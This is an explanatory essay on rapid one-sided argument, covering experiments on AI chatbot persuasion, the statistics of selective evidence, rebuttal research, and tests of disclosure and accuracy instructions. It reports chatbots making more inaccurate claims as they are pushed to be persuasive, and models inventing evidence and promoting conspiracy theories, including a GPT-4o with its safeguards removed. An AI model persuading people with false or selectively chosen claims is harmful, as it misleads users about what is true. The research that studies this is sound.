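In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive settings, 30.0% of the 22.5 claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% of the 5.6 claims in the average conversation. Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of what people read:

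| Conversations | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive settings | 15.75 | 6.75 |

Accurate claims more than tripled, while inaccurate ones rose more than sevenfold. About 35% of the additional claims were inaccurate, over twice the average rate.

Someone who believed every claim would have gained about eleven more true beliefs and six more false ones from the longer list than from the shorter one. They would still have been better off with the shorter list if a false belief does more than about twice as much harm as a true belief does good. But this count treats claims that scored below 50 as false, when some may be partly right, and few people remember 22 claims.

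The March 2025 version of GPT-4o is the most extreme case. It averaged 27.8 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and more than ten of those were inaccurate, which is more than the total number of claims it made with any of the other prompts.

AIhub quotes David Rand, a senior author of both this study and Lin's, as saying that arguments built on accurate claims can still "mislead by omission".

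### Accuracy depends on the side

A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on what it is arguing for. In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 0 to 100 accuracy scale, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's.

The AI checker could have been biased, so the researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the combined group leaned towards agreeing with each verdict. The researchers also had twelve other models write opening messages for 400 of the participants, and all twelve were less accurate when they argued for Trump.

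The difference was much smaller elsewhere. In Canada, the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre scored about 3 points below the one for Mark Carney, and in Poland, the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki scored about 6 points below the one for Rafał Trzaskowski. In an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, the chatbots for and against it were about equally accurate.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, suggests that the differences between candidates come from imbalances in what the models learned. For example, the models may have learned more accurate points in favour of one candidate than the other, but the experiments didn't test this.

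### Possible causes

Chatbots may run out of good facts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the explanation that anyone who needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones" and have to use worse ones. If chatbots use their best facts first, their accuracy should fall as a conversation goes on. In Lin's American experiment, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points with each message. The pro-Trump chatbot improved more, which narrowed the gap between the two chatbots from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the fourth. The rise counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because later messages may have contained fewer or vaguer claims.

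Chatbots may also invent details because their instructions require them. A model told to cite a study it has only partly memorized can still produce a plausible author, year and percentage. This would explain why larger open models were more accurate, since they have presumably memorized more. The chatbot in Lin's American experiment combined GPT-4o with a model from Perplexity, which offers models with web search. Its opening messages scored 66 for accuracy, against 62 for the best of the other twelve models, perhaps because it could look things up. Testing this explanation properly would require sorting the false claims into inventions and ordinary mistakes.

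There is some experimental support for a third possibility, that selecting replies for persuasiveness lowers accuracy. When the reward model chose the Llama models' replies, claim accuracy fell by 2.2 points, perhaps because it selected convincing replies whether or not they were true. But the chosen replies also contained more claims, which may have lowered accuracy for one of the other two reasons.

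By contrast, training the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised their claim accuracy by 4.9 points. Many of those conversations came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the smaller Llama model, so imitating it may have made the models more accurate. Companies also train chatbots on the answers users prefer. That could have made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate, but this is a guess.

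Using fewer facts doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more accurate. In Canada, the chatbots' accuracy scores fell by about 5 points when Lin and colleagues told them not to use facts. The same instruction made no clear difference in Poland.

### Newer models

Some models in use in 2026 are much more accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested GPT-5.6-terra in July 2026 on 60 issues from the 2025 study, with the same information prompt. The checker rated 95.7% of the model's 12,681 claims as accurate, and found no inaccurate claims in three-quarters of the conversations that contained any claims. The chatbot was still persuasive. Without any disclosure, people were 12.6 points more favourable to the policy after the conversation than before it.

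*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy, but the comparison was not controlled. GPT-5.6-terra made about two claims per message, whereas the chatbots in the third 2025 study made more than three with the same prompt. Its conversations were also shorter, with a limit of six rounds and a median of seven claims. Its accuracy could be lower in a conversation with 20 or 30 claims.

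Making fewer claims probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the second 2025 study, chatbots with the information prompt averaged about nine claims per conversation, not many more than GPT-5.6-terra. Yet GPT-4.5's claim accuracy with that prompt was only 56%. The checks also took place more than a year apart, so the checker had different web pages to search.

The lists were much longer in the 2026 contest with human persuaders, where the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A chatbot can therefore be more persuasive than people and at least as accurate. But 37 is an average across all the models, and the more accurate ones may have made fewer claims. Neither 2026 study gave the same model different prompts to test whether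 its accuracy fell as it made more claims.

Even a very accurate chatbot will make some false claims if it makes enough of them. If each claim has a 95.7% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of 37 claims is inaccurate.

### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

A chatbot might become less accurate because false claims persuade better, or falsehood might be a by-product of whatever makes it produce more claims. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that neither of the December 2025 papers says inaccurate information is more persuasive. Most of the evidence suggests that falsehood is a by-product, though some of that evidence is weaker than it looks.

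In the second 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is a poor test because the instruction barely changed the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot made nine claims per conversation, the average for the information prompt in that study, it made only about one extra false claim every four conversations. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, the effect on persuasion would have been far too small to detect.

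The imitation training has the same weakness. It had no significant effect on persuasion, but at these numbers of claims, it replaced a false claim with a true one, on average, less than once every two conversations. It still shows that developers can make a chatbot somewhat more accurate without making it noticeably less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared all versions of the chatbot, which had larger differences in accuracy. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found that versions that made more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three studies. The versions also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy on persuasion.

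In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the differences in persuasive impact between groups of conversations, while the number of all claims explained 89%. If false claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. But with only 13 averages, the gap between the two percentages may not mean much.

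Lin's American experiment gives a rougher comparison. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the much less accurate pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. The confidence intervals overlap, and the chatbots argued for different candidates, but the pro-Trump chatbot persuaded people despite its lower accuracy.

False claims therefore seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so they seem to add to a chatbot's persuasiveness even if they are a by-product. At the 2025 average of 0.30 points per claim, a chatbot with the most persuasive settings would lose about 2 of its 15.9 points if it dropped its 6.75 inaccurate claims. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since later claims seem to add less. The chatbot should lose nothing if it replaced the inaccurate claims with equally relevant true ones.

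### What listeners noticed

After each conversation in the 2026 contest, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The learning ratings in these studies therefore measure how informed people felt, and some of what they thought they had learned was false.

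Part of the reason may be that the persuaders' accuracy ratings contain errors, which would weaken any correlation. But accuracy varied widely between models, so people had real differences to notice.

Participants had little time to check anything. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of the AI's 37 claims, even before subtracting the time participants spent writing. The annotators who averaged three minutes per claim already had the relevant web pages in front of them. The platform also ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. People deciding how to vote might take more trouble over claims than paid participants did, but they would also have to want to check them.

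Knowing the subject may help a little. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among people who knew less. But the better-informed people may just have had firmer opinions, so this doesn't show that they recognised false claims.

People can know that someone is trying to persuade them without knowing which claims are false. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to change their minds. In the study of GPT-5.6-terra, people who had read the chatbot's instructions felt slightly more deceived than people who had seen no disclosure (2.02 against 1.78 on a seven-point scale). The chatbot's claims were almost equally accurate in the two groups, at 95.2% and 96.3%, so the extra suspicion probably came from knowing what the chatbot was trying to do.

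## What should a listener conclude from many arguments on one side?

A long list of arguments on one side is usually weak evidence, even if every argument is accurate, because a speaker with enough material to choose from can find many arguments for almost any conclusion.

One way to measure the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. The listener multiplies their odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Someone who starts at even odds and observes something four times as probable if the conclusion is true should end at odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

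What a listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose what to mention. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if the speaker is reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

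### Twelve points out of forty

As an invented example, suppose 40 considerations bear on whether a policy is good. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the policy if it is good and a 40% chance if it is bad, independently of the others. A good policy will have about 24 considerations in its favour, and a bad one about 16.

If someone draws 12 considerations at random and all of them favour the policy, that is strong evidence for it. The chance of this is 0.6¹², or 0.22%, if the policy is good, and 0.4¹², or 0.0017%, if it is bad. The ratio is 1.5¹², or about 130, so a listener who started at 50% should now be more than 99% sure that the policy is good.

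Now suppose an advocate reads all 40 and presents 12 that favour the policy. The advocate can do this whenever at least 12 of the 40 are favourable. For a bad policy, the chance of exactly k favourable considerations is C(40, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 40. Summing this from k = 0 to k = 11 gives a 7.1% chance of fewer than 12, so the advocate has enough material 92.9% of the time. For a good policy, the figure is over 99.9%. The presentation is therefore only about 1/0.929, or 1.08, times as likely for a good policy as for a bad one, and the listener should raise the probability that the policy is good from 50% to 52%.

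Statistical evidence has the same problem. Someone who can choose among 40 independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist has an 87% chance of finding at least one significant at the usual 5% level, according to a formula in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018).

People correct for this kind of selection, but not enough. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play a game in which a sender saw the colour of an urn and some balls from it, then chose which balls to show a receiver. The receiver guessed the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one.

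When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers guessed 82% on average, which is the correct answer for a ball drawn at random. When the sender had 50 balls and showed one A, the average guess fell to 64%. If senders always showed their best ball, the correct answer would have been about 50%, because 50 draws from a yellow urn almost always include an A. Some senders were reluctant to mislead and held back their As when the urn was yellow, so the correct answer was slightly higher. Receivers' guesses in this version were still about ten percentage points too high on average.

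### Arguments that share a source

Arguments also count for less when they depend on the same study or assumption. A creationist might say that the second law of thermodynamics rules out the origin of life, new species and complex organs. These are three claims, but they all fail if the law doesn't prevent order from arising naturally.

Suppose the 12 considerations drawn at random come from three studies, four from each, and those from the same study always point the same way. The listener has then seen only three independent results, and the ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, instead of 130.

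Arguments usually overlap only partly. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, the errors of any two estimates have the same correlation ρ, and n estimates are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 12 estimates are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to only 3.3.

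Applying both discounts in full to an advocate's list would be a mistake. Suppose all 40 considerations come in ten groups of four that always point the same way. To make 12 points, the advocate needs three favourable groups out of ten. The chance of that is 98.8% for a good policy and 83.3% for a bad one, a ratio of 1.19. This is slightly higher than 1.08, because an advocate with fewer independent considerations to choose from is more likely to find too few favourable ones.

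### When silence is bad news

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) examines how a listener should treat a speaker who leaves things out. In its model, a salesman can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom showed that the buyer should assume the worst about anything missing, and that the salesman will therefore disclose everything that matters.

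To see why, imagine a product with a safety score from 1 to 5. A salesman whose product scored 5 would reveal it, so silence means the score is at most 4. A salesman with a 4 would then reveal that too, and so on down to 1.

In the policy example, an advocate with unlimited time who stops after 12 points has in effect admitted that the other 28 count against the policy. The ratio is then 1.5¹² divided by 1.5²⁸, or about 1 to 657. The 12 points are therefore strong evidence against the policy, although they would be strong evidence for it if they had been drawn at random.

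The "Yeah, but..." listeners Scott describes drew the same inference about the biologist who never got to polonium halos, even though the biologist had a time limit. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts. The salesman then shows the k most favourable, and the buyer concludes only that the rest are no more favourable than the weakest one shown.

Two of Milgrom's assumptions don't hold when a speaker makes many claims quickly. His salesman can't say anything false, but Gish could. His buyer also knows how many facts there are, whereas someone listening to Gish or a chatbot doesn't know how many the speaker could choose from. Milgrom mentioned this second problem but did not explore it.

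*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models speakers who have large datasets about a product and choose which observations to disclose. A speaker can drop unfavourable observations until the rest look like the data a better product would have produced. The listener can't distinguish what remains from a small but complete dataset. Speakers with a lot of data and a bad product therefore gain, while honest speakers with a good product lose because the listener suspects them of dropping data too.

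### Checking part of a case

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) model a speaker who can lie and a listener who can check one fact. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker did well enough on average in two previous jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. Performance in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants the two to add up to at least 1.

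If the employer ignores what the worker says, the best rule is to call either reference and hire at 1/2 or above, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the employer instead lets the worker choose the reference and requires at least 2/3, the error rate falls to one in six. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule does better.

Sometimes the best rule is a random check. Say an employer wants a worker with at least two of three qualities, each equally likely to be present or absent. The employer should ask the worker to name two and check one of them at random. A worker with only one of the qualities passes the check half the time, so the overall error rate is 3/16, compared with 4/16 for the best rule without a random choice.

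Random checks should work well against a list with many false claims. If a third of the claims are false, five checks will find at least one of them 87% of the time. But Glazer and Rubinstein assumed that the listener knows which facts matter and can check any one of them conclusively. In a gallop, the speaker decides what to bring up, and a single check can take days. Random checks also don't detect selection, since the advocate's 12 points would pass every check. And they would find nothing wrong about 80% of the time if a listener made five checks on the most accurate chatbot in the previous section, whose claims were 95.7% accurate.

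The speaker in these models cares only about winning, but a speaker who also wants to inform the listener may not be much better. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) reports that even a small desire to persuade can cause a large loss of information if the speaker can't commit in advance to a way of choosing what to report.

### Why one-sided cases still count

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky argues that when someone is hired to argue for a conclusion, the conclusion they argue for is evidence only of who paid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that convincing arguments are hard to make, and that for many false claims a clever person with ordinary resources can't make one. Anyone who finds it easy to make convincing arguments for false claims is convinced by the wrong things.

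The policy example supports dkl9's argument. An advocate for a bad policy fails to find 12 points about 7% of the time, while an advocate for a good one fails only about once in 30,000 attempts. A failure therefore gives odds of about 2,200 to 1 against the policy. Finding all 12 points is only weak evidence for the policy, because an advocate was nearly certain to find them whether the policy was good or bad.

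A longer list from the same 40 considerations is also much better evidence. The ratio is about 7 if the advocate can produce 20 favourable points and about 68 if they can produce 24. A list is weak evidence when it is drawn from a much larger supply of considerations.

Letting the speaker choose can help the listener when the speaker has little to choose from. In the urn game, theory predicts a correlation between the receiver's guess and the true colour of 0.69 when three balls are drawn at random, 0.84 when the speaker chooses three from ten, and 0.22 when the speaker chooses three from 50. For real receivers, the correlations were 0.59, 0.62 and 0.15, so they gained almost nothing from the choice among ten and did much worse with 50.

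These calculations treat all arguments as equally strong, but a single strong argument can be better evidence than the whole list. Suppose a certain kind of fact has a 50% chance of being available if the policy is good but only a 1% chance if it is bad. Even if the advocate searched 40 places for such a fact, finding one gives a ratio of about 3, well above the 1.08 for 12 weak points. A listener with little time should probably ask for the best argument and ignore how many there are.

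True conclusions usually have many arguments in their favour, so it would be a mistake to ignore every long case. Kenneth Miller's rapid list of arguments against Gish was accurate, and a listener who rejected it for its length would have been wrong about evolution. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as cherry-picked. A listener who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to assume that the speaker is hiding more.

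Hearing from the other side helps, but equal numbers of arguments from each side can mislead. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of all observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One side shows only 9s and the other shows only 4s. If the audience sees equal numbers of each and takes the average, it gets 6.5.

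Cao and Sun solve this by giving each side the same number of slots, tying each slot to a particular observation in advance, and leaving a slot empty if that side withholds the observation. One side then fills a fifth of its slots and the other fills four-fifths, and the average is 5. A debate has no such slots, so a side with few good arguments can use all its time on them.

### When arguments are costly to produce

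The number of arguments is better evidence when each one takes work to find. Suppose an advocate needs an hour to research each consideration and doesn't know beforehand how it will turn out. The value of 12 favourable points then depends on how many considerations the advocate had time to research:

| Considerations researched | Chance of finding 12 if the policy is good | Chance if it is bad | Likelihood ratio |
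|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2% | 0.0017% | 130 |
| 15 | 9.1% | 0.19% | 47 |
| 20 | 59.6% | 5.7% | 10.5 |
| 30 | 99.2% | 56.9% | 1.7 |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 92.9% | 1.08 |

If listeners know that an advocate had only 15 hours, they should take 12 good points seriously. But a chatbot can go through all 40 considerations in seconds, and if it also invents some, the number of points it can make is unlimited and the ratio approaches 1.

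*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that choosing facts that will persuade someone is an NP-complete problem, which means that solutions are easy to check but generally hard to find. Checking a solution here means confirming that the selected facts would persuade the listener, which is much easier than finding out whether they are true. If AI gets good at finding such selections, a persuasive case will be weaker evidence that someone worked hard on it or had a lot of good material.

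Something like this has already happened to job applications. A letter tailored to the job used to take effort, and employers treated it as a sign of a good worker. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com would pay more for workers with customised applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. In a simulation where written applications carried no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

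In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on the same site. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, with a larger drop among experienced employers. Employers relied more on work histories, which applicants can't generate in a few seconds. A listener could similarly look at a speaker's track record, but a chatbot arguing under instructions may be accurate in one conversation and not in the next.

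## How can a flood of claims be answered or limited?

Answering some of a speaker's claims is usually better than answering none, but it can make the unanswered claims look more believable. Limits on the speaker may work better, if someone can impose them.

In competitive debating, a team concedes any argument it doesn't answer. Experiments with fact-checking labels suggest that ordinary people draw a milder version of the same inference, finding false claims slightly more believable when other claims are labelled and those are not. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 100, these participants rated the accuracy of the labelled headlines at 18.7, compared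 with 22.0 for false headlines in a control group that saw no warnings. But they rated the unlabelled false headlines at 22.9, and the true ones at 54.2, compared with 53.0 in the control group.

Those changes are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the warning. In a second experiment, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which stories they would consider sharing. The stamp cut sharing of false stories from 29.8% to 16.1%, but sharing of false stories without a stamp rose to 36.2%. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, this side effect reversed slightly, because a missing stamp now meant only that nobody had checked the story.

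People had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones were stamped "FALSE". Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% if none had been stamped. The inference was wrong only for the four unstamped false headlines.

In a debate, how much listeners trust a speaker's unanswered claims should depend on whether they think the opponent had time to answer them. Suppose half of a speaker's 60 claims are false and the opponent refutes seven of those. Of the remaining 53 claims, 30 (57%) are true. A listener who knows that the opponent ran out of time should therefore trust the unanswered claims only slightly more than before, but one who thinks the opponent had time to refute every false claim will believe all 53.

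Refuting seven claims also gives listeners a reason to doubt the speaker, which should lower their trust in the other 53. The headline experiments couldn't show this because the stories came from many different outlets. It isn't clear which effect is larger in a debate. An opponent could reduce the risk by saying which claims they accept, much as the "TRUE" stamps did, which they dispute and which they have no time to discuss. That takes a few seconds, though nobody seems to have tested it.

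### Answering the facts or exposing the method

A topic rebuttal answers a claim with the facts, and a technique rebuttal exposes the misleading method behind it. In a 2019 paper, two German psychologists compared them in six online experiments with 1,773 people. Participants heard or read a radio discussion in which a guest argued against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. A defender of the science then used one kind of rebuttal or both, or was absent.

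In one discussion, the guest said that nobody should have to accept a vaccine unless it was 100% safe. The topic rebuttal was that official laboratories monitor every batch. The technique rebuttal was that the guest was demanding the impossible, because no medical product, including aspirin, is 100% safe.

Topic rebuttals reduced the damage to people's attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and the damage to their intentions by 0.33. Technique rebuttals reduced each by 0.31. Combining the two had no clear advantage over using one. The guest did the most damage when nobody replied, and the replies did not backfire even among people who distrusted vaccines. But in five of the six experiments, the discussion usually left people less favourable to the science than before, even with a defender present.

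Rebutting the techniques behind claims looks promising against a flood because one explanation can cover many claims. Psychologists have listed five techniques that science deniers use repeatedly: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, faulty logic and selective evidence. At two minutes each, an opponent could explain all five in ten minutes, while answering 60 claims one at a time would take two hours.

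The experiments didn't test this use, however, because the guest made only two arguments and the defender had time to answer both. Listeners to a real gallop would have to work out for themselves which of the 60 claims used which technique. Showing that an argument is misleading also doesn't show that its conclusion is false, so a debater who exposes only the techniques may leave people wondering what is true.

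### A few full answers or many short ones

The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that more counterarguments generally reduced belief in a false claim further, as long as they were relevant. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) reports that this was the only study that had directly tested whether too many counterarguments overwhelm an audience and backfire, and that it found no such effect. The need for relevance fits the finding that weak arguments can make strong ones less persuasive.

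Ecker's experiments dealt with several answers to one claim, but Gish's opponents faced many claims and had time to answer only a few, so they had to choose between thorough answers and short ones. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* recommends thorough answers, which explain how people know the claim is false and what is true instead. It warns that the false belief may survive without this detail.

In another study by Ecker and colleagues, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, both simple retractions and short factual refutations reduced belief in false claims. In a 15-minute rebuttal, an opponent could give seven two-minute answers or 30 answers of 30 seconds. The short answers would do more good overall if each were more than about a quarter as effective as a long one. They would also leave fewer claims unanswered, which could reduce any implied truth effect. But a 30-second answer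 to Gish's argument from the second law of thermodynamics might have almost no effect on someone who has never studied physics.

Another approach is to warn the audience before the speaker begins, which psychologists call inoculation. Its drawback, according to the handbook, is that someone has to know in advance which misleading techniques the audience will meet. That was feasible with Gish, who had been debating for years and liked to stick to a few topics. A warning about volume would take even less preparation. A moderator could tell the audience that the speaker will probably make more claims than anyone can answer, and that silence about a claim doesn't mean agreement. This would directly address the "Yeah, but..." problem, though it too seems to be untested.

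### Attacking the weakest claim

In his book *Win Every Argument*, the journalist Mehdi Hasan offers a method for beating a galloper, which Boing Boing (2023) summarises in three steps. The opponent should single out weak claims and debunk them, tell the audience that the flood is a deliberate tactic, and refuse to move on until the galloper has dealt with the rebuttal.

In a 2019 post on The NESS, the neurologist Steven Novella says he often agrees to continue an informal discussion only if it stays on one claim. He says his opponents usually try to change the subject as soon as they are losing. The philosopher Robert Talisse told Raw Story that Kamala Harris should call out Donald Trump's gallop and then return to the topic. He also advised viewers to read the transcript after watching a debate, and said he was always surprised by how much of it he didn't remember hearing.

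All this advice comes from experience, not from experiments. Naming the gallop is a kind of technique rebuttal, but the German experiments tested rebuttals that exposed particular errors in reasoning, not ones that objected to the number of claims. Refusing to move on requires being able to interrupt. Hasan can do that when he interviews a politician, but Gish's opponents had to let him finish his opening.

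Singling out the weakest claim can also be unfair. If each of 60 claims has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one is false. A careful opponent can therefore embarrass almost anyone who makes 60 claims, even someone who is right about nearly all of them. Gish could have done this to Kenneth Miller by finding one mistake in Miller's list of reasons why the science did not support creationism and talking only about that, and the audience would have learned very little about evolution.

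Scott's advice carries the same risk. She told scientists who insisted on debating to attack the claims creationists would prefer to hide, for example by quoting the creationist Henry Morris on Satan causing the moon's craters. The quotation might well make an audience laugh at Morris, and it is fair evidence about his judgement. But a creationist could drop the claim about craters and keep all their claims about fossils.

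A fairer response would be for the opponent to attack the claims that the speaker's case depends on, ask the speaker to name their best claim, or check a few claims at random in front of the audience. Random checks would be difficult because the opponent would need to know enough to answer any of the claims.

Calling something a Gish gallop has a similar problem, because anyone can say it about any long case. The accusation is most convincing when the person making it also shows that the claims are bad.

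### Replies to something closer to a flood

No experiment seems to have tested any of these methods against a real flood of claims. The closest test is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 3,996 Americans each talked with a chatbot that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about.

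In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised participants' belief in a theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for that theory. They then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut every false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

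So a complete answer can undo the effect of a long list, at least immediately afterwards. But unlike a debater, the second chatbot had no opponent and no shared time limit, and people had just learned that the first chatbot had probably misled them. It also had less to refute than a debater facing Gish, because the first chatbot made about 13 checkable claims for its position per conversation, and only three or four were clearly false.

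Peng and Grimmelmann propose promoting replies that win approval from people on both sides of an issue, so that corrections on social media are seen and believed. In a roughly similar system on the social network X, called Community Notes, users write notes to correct misleading posts, and X displays a note once people with different viewpoints have rated it helpful. Early evidence suggests that the notes are accurate and persuasive and reduce sharing, but collecting enough ratings takes time, and a post spreads fastest early on. Most posts in a flood will also never get a note, and the lack of one could make them look more credible.

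### Limits on a debater

Scott preferred to prevent a flood of claims by debating one narrow topic at a time. In her format, one debater speaks for 10 minutes, the other rebuts for 5, and the first replies for 2. They then swap roles for a second topic, so each side speaks for 17 minutes in total. The opening is twice as long as the rebuttal, whereas in Gish's preferred timetable it is four times as long.

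Scott took the Institute for Creation Research's refusals to debate this way as a sign that the format would work. She may have been right, but a touring speaker could also turn it down because audiences who came for a show might not enjoy a series of short exchanges about narrow topics.

The refusals do show a weakness in her plan. A speaker who benefits from making many claims has no reason to accept a limit, so somebody else has to insist on it. The organisers can do that if they are willing to lose the speaker, but Gish's hosts were often churches that wanted him to win.

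### Telling people what a chatbot is for

A chatbot can't refuse to take part, so in principle the company that runs it or a government can set the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the study by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr that found most of GPT-5.6-terra's claims accurate, tested whether this disclosure is enough.

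The researchers randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had the information prompt and argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third group saw the same label, but their card also said that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion and to hide that goal. The card named the policy and quoted the instructions word for word. The chatbot's server had no data on which group a person was in, so the chatbot could not adjust to the disclosure.

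| Disclosure | People | Shift towards the policy (points) | Claims per message | Claim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 | 2.00 | 96.3% |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 | 1.98 | 95.6% |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 497 | 6.3 | 2.04 | 95.2% |

The AI label made almost no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about two points in either direction. The label gave people little new information, since 98% of the group without it also knew that they had talked to an AI.

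Disclosing the intent cut the shift in opinion roughly in half. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the reduction was 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. People who saw the full disclosure said they had argued back more in their heads, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with about 7% in the other groups. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it and more strongly favoured penalties for such campaigns.

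People who saw the disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those who didn't, so leaving early doesn't explain the reduction. The effect of noticing the disclosure may be larger than 6.8 points, since only 79% remembered it afterwards. Among those who did, the researchers estimate a reduction of 8.6 points.

The chatbot made about the same number of claims in each group, and nearly all were accurate. The disclosure therefore worked by making people less willing to accept the claims, not by reducing their number. People were right to discount the claims even though most were true, because a list of true claims chosen by an advocate is weak evidence. The experiment can't show whether they discounted them by the right amount.

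The experiment has other limits. It tested the intent, the method and the instruction to conceal together, so any one of them could have produced most of the effect. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive before. Each person saw the disclosure only once, and people may learn to ignore it as they ignore cookie notices. A campaign that wants to mislead people could also lie about its instructions in the disclosure.

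### Telling a chatbot to be accurate

A company can also instruct its chatbot to make only accurate claims. Costello and colleagues tried this in the third of their conspiracy experiments. In the first two, they had explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. These are the results for all three, where a claim counts as false if an AI fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for the theory | Change in belief, arguing against it | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
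|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The company's safeguards barely helped. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. The instruction to be accurate cut the model's effect by more than 60% when it promoted a theory, but did little to change its ability to argue against one.

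Roughly half of this drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory as the researchers had asked, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard version's.

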